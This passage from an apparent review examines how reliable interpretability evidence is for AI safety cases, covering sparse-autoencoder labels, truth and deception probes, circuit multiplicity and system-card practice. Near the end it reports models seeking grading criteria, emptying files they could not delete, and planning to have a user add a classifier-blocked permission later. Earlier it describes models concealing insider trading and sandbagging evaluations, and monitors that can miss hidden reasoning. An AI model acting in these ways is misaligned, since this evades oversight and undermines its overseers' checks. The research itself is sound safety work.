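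Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret by the usual automatic score, most fired on more than half of the new passages, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. People who compared the missed passages with the originals, without knowing which were which, judged 79 per cent of the missed passages indistinguishable. They said the same of 83 per cent of passages that had activated the feature, so poor imitations do not explain the misses. Features performed worse on average in larger autoencoders.

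About 6 per cent of clear-looking features miss at least half of their cases. This figure may be too low for safety work, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens. The test would have excluded the rarely active features that Grosse's sketch depends on.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers inspect features from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and judge their labels, then used software to extend those judgements to all 16,384 features. Depending on the researcher, 45 to 51 per cent of the features counted as well explained. Most of the others had no coherent pattern to describe, so rewording their labels could not fix the problem. These percentages are rough, since the software's results often differed from those of a more careful review. But relying on automatic scores alone was worse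 in one important respect, because it classed 58 per cent of the incoherent features in the review sample as well explained.

One of the experts also found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Examining the features one at a time would not reveal this fault, because each label looked accurate on its own.

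### "Reasoning" features

The labels that matter for safety usually name something more abstract than spelling. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined features that a common method would label "reasoning". The method selects the features whose activity differs most between ordinary text and text in which a model works through a problem. However, worked solutions also contain many words like "wait", "let" and "therefore".

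The researchers inserted a few words typically associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They analysed some of the remaining features using counterexamples written by a language model. Text in the style of reasoning but without the substance, such as a rambling complaint about a noisy coffee machine, activated these features. They were suppressed when a worked solution was paraphrased to keep its logic but change its wording. No feature met the team's strict definition of a genuine reasoning feature, which must respond to reasoning in any wording and be unaffected by its typical vocabulary.

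Sparsity may also be a cause here. A word like "wait" produces nearly the same activation every time, while reasoning varies from one problem to the next. Suppose both have a strength of 1, but the word lies along one direction and the reasoning is spread over 100, with about 0.1 on each. In the simplest case, a sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the word's coefficient falls to 0.8 and nearly all of the reasoning is lost. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised autoencoder, though they present it as motivation for their tests and not as a model of how real autoencoders train.

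Developers should relabel these features as detectors of certain words and styles. A developer who had claimed to use them to monitor a model's hidden reasoning would have been monitoring its vocabulary, and could have missed hidden reasoning in plainer language.

### Do features have the effects their labels suggest?

Interventions on autoencoder features have produced better results than those on GPT-2's neurons, at least for features tied to particular words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predicted from a model's weights which word each feature should promote, then removed the feature and measured the change in that word's score. The change was larger than for a comparison feature in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. But only about a quarter of the features in their two Gemma models met their own thresholds for being tied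 in this way to a coherent group of words. They argue that labels based on activating text can't specify what the other features do.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that fire on a single word. Deleting them lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 layers tested. With one family of autoencoders, though, the model largely compensated, and the word recovered to within a factor of two of its previous rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98 per cent of the time. For those features, the claim "this feature contributes to producing the word" should be separated from "the model needs this feature to produce the word", because other parts of the model can do the same job. A developer who disabled such a feature to suppress a dangerous output would have reported a safeguard that barely worked.

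A feature can also have the right effect and still be useless for monitoring, because it never fires when the concept is present. Bal (2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*) built a small artificial model whose true features were known and looked for autoencoder features pointing in the same directions. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matches failed in this way, compared with 17 of 22 in a deliberately poor one. The same audit of a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small found one failure among seven matches, which is too few to estimate a rate.

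Some of the failures came from pairs of concepts that share one direction, with, say, "hot" at one end and "cold" at the other. The autoencoder's features cannot be negative, so a feature pointing towards "hot" never fires for "cold". Pushing that feature below zero still makes the model's output colder. A safety case therefore could not cite successful steering, such as Templeton and colleagues achieved with Claude 3 Sonnet, as evidence that the same features would detect the concepts they steer.

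### Automatic revision of labels

Language models can correct labels as well as write them. Bills and colleagues had already raised scores by asking GPT-4 to suggest counterexamples, running them through GPT-2 and rewriting the label based on the results. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) exposed overly broad labels with harder counterexamples, which closely resemble the activating sentences but do not activate the feature. Their method also splits a label into components, so that it can record two unrelated meanings for one feature.

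*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates a feature's label from the feature's direction in the model instead of from a sample of text. This could help with rare features, for which there is little text to sample, though someone would still need examples to check the label.

Automatic revision can improve feature labels, but it can also change them without a researcher's decision. The owners of a safety case that cites the old label may learn of the change late.

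### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers can search directly for a direction that carries some piece of information, without training an autoencoder. In subspace patching, they run a model on two prompts and copy the activation along one direction from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to match the second prompt, they may conclude that the model stores the information along that direction.

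In November 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this conclusion can be false even when the patch works perfectly. For example, a model might have two internal quantities. The first is 1 for prompts about Priya and −1 for prompts about Tom, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would strongly affect the answer if it changed, but is always 0 in normal use. A Priya prompt therefore gives (1, 0) and a Tom prompt gives (−1, 0).

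Patching either quantity alone doesn't change the answer, because the model doesn't use the first and the second is 0 in both prompts. Patching along the diagonal between them does change it. To move the Priya prompt to the Tom prompt's position along the diagonal, the patch subtracts 1 from both quantities, giving (0, −1). The second quantity is now active, and it changes the answer. The patch has created a route from the name to the answer that the model does not ordinarily use.

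Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2's indirect object task and in factual recall. They also connected it to the editing results described earlier, because an edit that works through a dormant route would succeed regardless of where the fact is stored. They gave an example in which patching found a direction that the model did use, and they did not reject the technique altogether.

Two months later, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied that "illusion" was the wrong description. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the formal definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attributed the examples found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Several of those who replied had developed the method being criticized,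 which is a reason to check their argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

The two sides disagree about how often the problem occurs and how to diagnose it. The arithmetic of the example is not in doubt. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, still used it to show that a successful edit does not identify the natural mechanism. This is an undercutting defeater for claims based on patching alone. Suppose a developer had reported in a safety document that a model's decision to comply with a harmful request "passes through" a patched direction. The developer could still use the direction to change the decision, but a monitor that tracked it might be measuring a quantity with no influence on what the model does.

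### Truth probes

Most probes learn from examples that people have labelled. This is a problem if a model knows things that its overseers don't. In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way round it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. It then looks for a probe *p* that makes the following quantity small, where *p* is the probability that a statement is true:

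(*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe that avoids commitment by giving 0.5 to both. The formula doesn't use the correct answer. Across six models and ten datasets, the resulting probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers. They also stayed accurate when prompts encouraged a model to give wrong answers.

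A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many properties other than truth satisfy the same formula. If half of the questions end with "banana" and half with "shed", a probe could give *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0 for every banana question, and the reverse for every shed question. Both terms would then be zero, although the probe has learned nothing about truth.

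That proof allows any probe, but the simple probes used in practice might have been unable to learn such a rule, so the team ran experiments. When they added random words to the prompts, the probes often learned to distinguish the words. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to predict her opinion. The method seemed to find whichever property was most prominent in the activations, and on the original datasets that property had happened to correlate with the correct answer.

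The accuracy figures from 2022 still hold for those datasets, but the claim that the method finds a model's knowledge was methodologically flawed. A safety document that relied on the method to catch lies could have missed cases where the model flatters a user by agreeing with a false belief, because a probe that tracks the user's opinion will label the model's answer as truthful.

### Deception probes

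Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who had questioned Grosse's sketch, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* in February 2025 with colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They trained probes on labelled examples, in one case using the difference between a model's activations when told to be honest and when told to be dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour by Llama 3.3 70B, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation.

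The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the main probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

Arithmetic supports their caution. If a model gives a million responses a day and 10 are deceptive, the probe would probably catch all 10, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer would have to read roughly a thousand flagged responses to find one real case.

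The test examples raise a more basic problem. In November 2025, Smith, Nanda and Chughtai, who also co-wrote the Apollo paper, argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they would need to evaluate any such detector. A false statement counts as strategic deception only if the model knows better and intends to mislead. The model may instead be mistaken, playing a role or following an instruction, and its words alone often do not show which. The three thought workarounds such as training models to deceive were useful but insufficient. A probe could learn to recognise the artificial cases and miss the natural ones.

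These arguments narrow the original result without overturning it. The probe detects the kinds of deception in its test sets, which mostly contain situations that researchers set up to produce deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose criteria for claims about autoencoder features, under which good performance on unseen data counts as moderate evidence for a detector. Stronger evidence would include tests in new settings and checks for confounding, such as whether the probe responds to the topic of insider trading rather than to deception. A system card that quoted "0.999" as the probe's ability to detect deception would have presented a result about a few scenarios as a claim about the model's behaviour in general.

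### Google DeepMind's negative results

Probes were also the baseline when Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results and said it would give work on autoencoders a lower priority.

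An ordinary probe on the model's activations performed almost perfectly, and no single autoencoder feature matched it. Probes that combined several features fitted the training data but did worse on the new kinds of request. Training an autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example in which the choice of training data mattered, a "refusal" feature that was found with chat data and did not carry over to web text.

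Other comparisons gave similar results, with some exceptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in one study, classifiers built on autoencoder features beat a simple alternative, but in another the advantage shrank once researchers gave the alternative an equally good way of combining information across a text. In a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, ordinary activations scored 84.5 and autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers.

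The benchmarks may be part of the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using two metrics in the standard test suite. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines can rival trained autoencoders on four common measures.

The main reply to the negative results is that the experiments tested sparse autoencoders for the wrong use. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. A probe will usually do better if a developer already knows what to look for and has examples, but an autoencoder can suggest things that nobody had thought to look for. The DeepMind team also expected autoencoders to remain useful for exploration, so the two positions partly agree.

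The revision narrows a claim about a whole method. A safety document written in 2024 might have called a monitor built from autoencoder features the best available way to detect harmful requests, even though a simpler probe would have caught more of them. The choice is harder for Grosse's sketch, because a probe would need the same scarce examples of planned sabotage.

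## How much interpretability claims depend on the analyst's choices

The case histories cover only claims that somebody rechecked, so they cannot show how often competent analysts would disagree. To measure this, researchers can run every analysis that an expert might defend on one model and one behaviour, and count how many reach the same conclusion. They can also apply a method to a network that has learned nothing and see whether it still produces a finding.

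### One behaviour analysed 15,840 ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, took the first approach with GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Researchers have been revising the circuit for this task since 2022. Mahale was motivated by European law, which requires developers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is useful in such a document only if a second analyst with the same model and software would have reported a compatible one.

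The software treats GPT-2 small as a graph of 32,491 connections between components. It estimates how much replacing the signal on each connection would change the output, and keeps the most important connections as the circuit. The analyst chooses how to score a connection's importance, what to put in place of a removed signal (zero, for example, or an average), and which altered prompts to take replacement signals from. The analyst also picks a metric for how well the circuit matches the model and a threshold it must meet, which together determine how many connections the circuit keeps. Finally, the analyst chooses the wording of the test sentences and which random sample of them to use.

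Mahale took every option for these seven choices from a published implementation and fixed the plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold, and 7,561 produced one. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a developer might file. The main version of the statement records whether the circuit lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The program always gives the same circuit the same statement, so any disagreement between statements comes from the analyses.

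Mahale measured disagreement in two ways. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses drawn at random yield different statements. The modal share is the proportion of analyses that yield the commonest statement. If *N* is the number of analyses and *n*ᵢ the number that yield statement *i*, then:

flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

modal share = largest *n*ᵢ / *N*

Suppose ten analysts study the same model. Four report "early layers, distributed", three report "late layers, sparse" and three report "middle layers, moderate". Ten analyses form 45 pairs. The group of four contains 6 matching pairs and each group of three contains 3, so 12 pairs match and 33 differ. The flip rate (the share of pairs that differ) is 33/45, or 73 per cent, and the modal share (the share of analysts who gave the most common answer) is 40 per cent. If nine of the ten had agreed, only the 9 pairs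 that include the tenth would differ, so the flip rate would be 20 per cent and the modal share 90 per cent.

The real results were very close to the first of these examples. Statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1 per cent, far below what Mahale would require for a regulatory filing. The second, "late layers, sparse", accounted for 28.5 per cent and contradicts the most common one, though both describe the same behaviour of the same model.

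Standardising the analysts' choices one at a time did not help much, as the table shows. The metric mattered most.

| What Mahale held constant or left out | Pairs of analyses that still differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Same random sample of sentences | 73.1% |
| Same replacement for removed signals | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Circuit size left out of the statement and held fixed | 27.1% |

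The last row is the most favourable comparison because it covers only whether two circuits with the same number of connections lie mostly in the same part of the model. It also averages very different cases. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections received the same statement, but at every size up to 2,000 connections, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs disagreed on the full statement.

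Circuit size also distorted the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random sets of connections, matched in size to the discovered circuits, and ran them through the same program. Over the whole pool, the random sets disagreed in 67.7 per cent of pairs, less often than the real circuits, because large random sets touch every component in the model and so all receive the same statement. With size held fixed, the real circuits disagreed less often than the random sets, in 27.5 per cent of pairs compared with 42.3 per cent. The discovered circuits therefore carry information about the model, though most of their advantage comes from the smallest ones.

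The experiment covers one model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model but had not done so by publication. The flip rate also gives equal weight to every combination of settings, including some that few analysts would choose, and more than half of the surviving analyses used the same metric, because most circuits failed under the others. Two real teams would probably share more conventions and so disagree less than 73 per cent of the time. But a developer could have arrived at either of the two leading statements without doing anything improper, and a reader who saw only one would have no sign of the other.

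### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

The circuits may differ only in detail and all describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. It studies a copying task in which a model that has read "lamp river seven coin", followed later by "lamp river seven", should continue with "coin". Only the words changed, from rare to common. The team extracted circuits from five models for four bands of word frequency and a mixture of them, three times each, for a total of 75 circuits.

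In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37 per cent of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same band shared hardly more, at 38.5 per cent, so the low overlap between bands is not good evidence that the model handles rare and common words by separate mechanisms.

The circuits for different bands were also largely interchangeable. Connections found only in one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. The team also copied the model's internal state from a sentence in one band into a sentence in another. Outside the smallest model, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both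 sentences came from the same band.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can find one when it exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall it from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first symbol. In six networks, direct interventions confirmed that copying and recall used different components. The same procedure then found that connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

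Mahale knew of this work and responded by testing whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable. If they were, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of sentences, but much of that agreement could be coincidence. Two circuits that are each right 80 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on 68 per cent of sentences (0.8² + 0.2²). Mahale's circuits scored 0.015 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, where 0 means no more agreement than unrelated mistakes would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

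This does not fully answer the objection. Except in their smallest model, Makou and colleagues compared circuits that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale's smallest circuits got only about half of the sentences right, so they are hardly rival explanations of how the model succeeds. Among Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95 per cent of the time, agreement reached 92 per cent, although kappa remained below 0.05.

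The two sets of results may be more compatible than they appear. In the four larger models that Makou and colleagues studied, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. The circuits were on average 88 to 96 per cent accurate, and if their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 79 to 92 per cent. So in both papers, good circuits seem to share most of their right answers and few of their mistakes. That much agreement would be enough for someone who wants to know how a model normally copies a word, but not for a safety case about rare failures.

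Makou and colleagues also identified a testing choice that makes circuits look better than they are. Some researchers test a circuit by keeping only its connections. Others keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the software had rejected. Across the five models, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. A faithfulness figure can therefore mean very different things depending on the test used.

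Results for individual features can depend on the wording of the input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced single words with synonyms, looking for damaging replacements, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The average overlap was between 37 and 79 per cent, depending on the model and the tool. In their illustration, features about growing a pathogen are replaced by features about workplace culture. The tools don't account for all of the difference, since the underlying model changed its prediction for 21 per cent of these rewordings.

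### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity appeared related to the people's emotions. It had tested many places without accounting for some passing by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model. The researchers replaced all of its weights with random numbers, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and trained a probe on the activations. The probe still distinguished positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, even though the randomized network had learned nothing.

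A probe can succeed on a random network because the network scrambles its input without destroying it. The words "wonderful" and "terrible" still produce different activations, and the probe learns from the labelled examples which is which. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available at that point in the network, but does not show that training put it there. The paper's remedy is to repeat the analysis on a randomised copy of the network and see how much of the result remains. If a probe were 85 per cent accurate on the trained model and 70 per cent accurate on the random copy, only the 15-point difference could count as evidence of something the model had learned. When the researchers applied such a comparison to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

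This kind of comparison, called a null test, can reveal errors that a case history cannot. Nobody has an independent record of what a trained model contains, so a false finding about it can survive until someone happens to check it. But any claim about what a random network learned in training must be false, because it was never trained.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem as probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They then had a language model label the features and score the labels. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance only when the team gave the network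 fresh random noise in place of each word.

The labels for the random networks were accurate. Each word enters such a network in the same form every time, so a feature can fire reliably on "Tuesday" and be correctly labeled "Tuesday". Features in random networks mostly fired on one word or a few, at every depth, while those in trained models became less tied to particular words in the later layers. A good score is therefore evidence that a label fits its feature, but not that the feature reflects something the model learned.

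*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to where they started. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. These scores therefore can't show that ordinary autoencoders have learned anything useful. The result doesn't prove that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing useful, because the restricted versions' unfrozen parts could still learn, and in one version each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

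In the same paper, the researchers trained four designs of autoencoder on artificial activations they had generated from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. This is a bad sign for Grosse's sketch, which depends on features that hardly ever fire.

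### Misleading scores and unrepeatable results

Circuit-finding software uses faithfulness scores to choose between candidate circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether circuits with higher scores also match the full model's answers more often on new prompts. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. Among circuits found by four automated methods, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model less often in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs.

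A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still pick the wrong answer, because the usual score compares probabilities rather than answers. Suppose the model gives "Priya" 51 per cent and "Tom" 49 per cent. A circuit that gives "Priya" 49 per cent and "Tom" 51 per cent scores as almost perfectly faithful, even though it picks the wrong name. A circuit that gives "Priya" 90 per cent picks the right name but scores far worse.

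Geng and colleagues point to another cause, which they call context distortion. To test a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the model, so the circuit's components receive inputs they would not get in normal operation. A circuit may score well because it performs well on these unusual inputs. The team selected 100 persistent cases in which the worse circuit scored higher. When they restored some of the original signals, the better circuit scored higher in 96 of them.

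The score's reliability depended heavily on the kind of replacement signal. For a task about completing a range of years, the team generated circuits by swapping parts of a published circuit for parts outside it. The score ranked 4.4 per cent of pairs of these circuits wrongly when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. With signals from other prompts, the errors were usually small. On the four tasks in real language models, the preferred circuit was on average 1 to 4 percentage points worse than the one it beat. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because the team's measure of behaviour also involves replacing signals.

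All of these studies assume that the code does what the paper describes. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Story is Not the Science* by building MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that rerun interpretability research. They applied it to 30 projects: 10 attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, 10 other projects by AI agents, and 10 code repositories by human researchers. Over 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

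In one project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the model's. A rerun gave 0.72, and the figures differed because the agent had originally used only a subset of the examples. The true result was better, but a reader of the report could not have known that the reported figure was in doubt.

Human experts using the same checklists agreed with the system more than 80 per cent of the time. The system found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had identified and another 51 they had missed. When the team stopped the system from running the code, agreement fell to about 45 per cent. This suggests that an outside reviewer who receives only a written account of an interpretability result would have difficulty checking it.

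The 90 per cent figure counts projects in which at least one of three automated runs found a problem. Many of these failures were missing software packages or similar faults, so the figure does not measure how often findings are false. AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects, and a single expert, who also co-wrote the paper, checked each project. Measuring how often published claims are wrong would require repeating the exercise on a random sample of human and AI papers and separating broken code from wrong conclusions.

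### Why several explanations can fit equally well

Better code and better scores would remove some of the disagreement between analysts, but probably not all of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the field's standards are strict enough to single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. The paper applies this idea to explanations.

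In one study, researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to report whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that performed the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each one under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

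This can happen in a simple network with two inputs and two groups of neurons. The first group checks whether at least one input is on, then rules out the case where both are. The second checks whether only the first input is on or only the second is. Each group adds half a point to a total when its condition holds, and the network outputs "yes" if the total is above a quarter of a point.

Suppose a network contains two groups of components, and each can produce the right answer for every input on its own. Two analysts who isolate different groups will report different algorithms, each with perfect faithfulness, and neither will have made a mistake. If one of them switches off a group to see whether the network needs it, the answers will stay the same and the group will appear irrelevant. Testing more prompts will not settle which explanation to choose, because both are correct for every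 possible input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient for the behaviour. It distinguishes this from underspecification, in which many rules fit the data and the analyst cannot tell which one is at work. Underspecification mainly affects probes and autoencoders, as with the truth probes that learned to track Alice's opinion. Restricting which kinds of explanation are acceptable can reduce underspecification, whereas overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions, such as switching off both groups at once.

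When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network to do several tasks at once, perhaps because less of the network was then unused. These counts depend on a strict definition, under which the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons counts as two incompatible explanations. These networks were also very small. The team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but nobody can carry out such a count on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

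Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. If a developer claims only that switching off a certain circuit stops the model from writing malware, other explanations don't matter as long as the effect is reliable. But if the developer claims that the model can't write malware without that circuit, a second sufficient mechanism makes the claim false. Grosse's sketch depends on a claim of this second kind, that the model cannot commit sabotage without triggering the monitors.

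The theory implies that some behaviours may have no single right explanation, at least by the field's present standards. The case histories could not have settled this. In the dispute over how networks combine shuffles, for example, it was reasonable to hope that further work would show which explanation was right.

### What correlations, interventions and counterfactuals support

An analyst also chooses how to word a conclusion, and the wording often goes further than the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims using a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, often pictured as a ladder. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The paper's main example is refusal, which the table also uses.

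| Kind of evidence | What the researcher finds | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Certain activations predict whether the model will refuse | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new ways of tricking the model |
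| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model granted, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that case | The same change would work for other requests |

Most current methods belong on the first two rungs. The label on an autoencoder feature is correlational evidence, because it predicts when the feature will fire, not what it does. Circuit discovery provides interventional evidence, because researchers remove or replace parts of the model and observe the result. Joshi and colleagues note that people often describe both in language that belongs on higher rungs. Someone might call a feature "the honesty feature", for instance, or a circuit "the" cause of a behaviour.

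The ladder shows what kind of evidence a claim needs, but evidence of the right kind may still not settle the question. In the network with two groups of neurons, for example, removing one group is a proper intervention. It correctly shows that the network can produce the answer without that group, but not whether the group contributes to the answer when it is present.

Counterfactual claims are the hardest to support, and Joshi and colleagues consider them largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. Unlike a doctor, who cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, a developer can rerun the model on the same prompt with one internal state changed. It is hard to know what that change meant, though, because an edit intended to add "harmful intent" may also alter the topic or tone. The new output then shows the combined effect of all three.

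Safety arguments can depend on counterfactuals without stating them. In Grosse's sketch, the developer treats a month without alerts as evidence that the model has not attempted sabotage. That inference assumes that the monitored features would have fired if the model had been planning sabotage. A correlation between the features and harmful text does not establish this, and neither do the experiments on model organisms, which are interventions on a different model.

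## How system cards, risk reports and outside reviews record corrections now

Developers already publish the kinds of interpretability claims that researchers have had to revise, and they often do so on the day they announce a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, devotes 32 of its roughly 250 pages to the model's internals. Anthropic offered the model only to partners for defensive work, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Most outsiders could not test the model themselves, so they depended heavily on the written record.

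### Feature labels in the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. To find features worth watching, an automated pipeline built pairs of texts that differed in a single concept, such as deception, distress or reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended). The researchers also added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts. For the features it discusses, the card usually shows the passages that activated them most and the words they promote, so readers can partly judge whether a label fits. It does not report how often a feature stays inactive when the behaviour is present, the fault that absorption causes.

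Anthropic used the features partly as a search tool. It sampled transcripts during training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1 per cent relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the pipeline discarded groups in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model writing a story about a deceitful character. Researchers read the most worrying groups themselves. This process resembles the monitor in Grosse's sketch, except that Anthropic did not present the unflagged transcripts as evidence of safety.

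A wrong label does limited damage in a search like this. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model looked through a file system for its task's grading criteria. If somebody later relabels the feature, the transcript will still show the model looking for the criteria.

Other findings depend on how a feature is labelled. In another transcript, the model needed to delete files as part of a change, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. Meanwhile, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic accepted that the solution was valid but worried that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". The feature is the only evidence given for that representation. If a wider sample showed that the feature responds to apologies of any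 kind, the model's action would be a sensible workaround for a bug.

Anthropic narrowed one interpretation in the system card itself. A safety classifier had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned to have the user add it later. Features for policy violations and secrecy fired, which might suggest that the model knew it was doing wrong. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its descriptions indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model getting round a check, but not that it considered this wrong.

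Interventions complicated another label, "unsafe and risky code". In one session, the feature with this label fired periodically while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Amplifying the feature made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse to go on, rather than search more. Suppressing it also reduced the searching, because the model then kept to ordinary methods. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and a negative connotation, which leads to refusal when it is strong enough.

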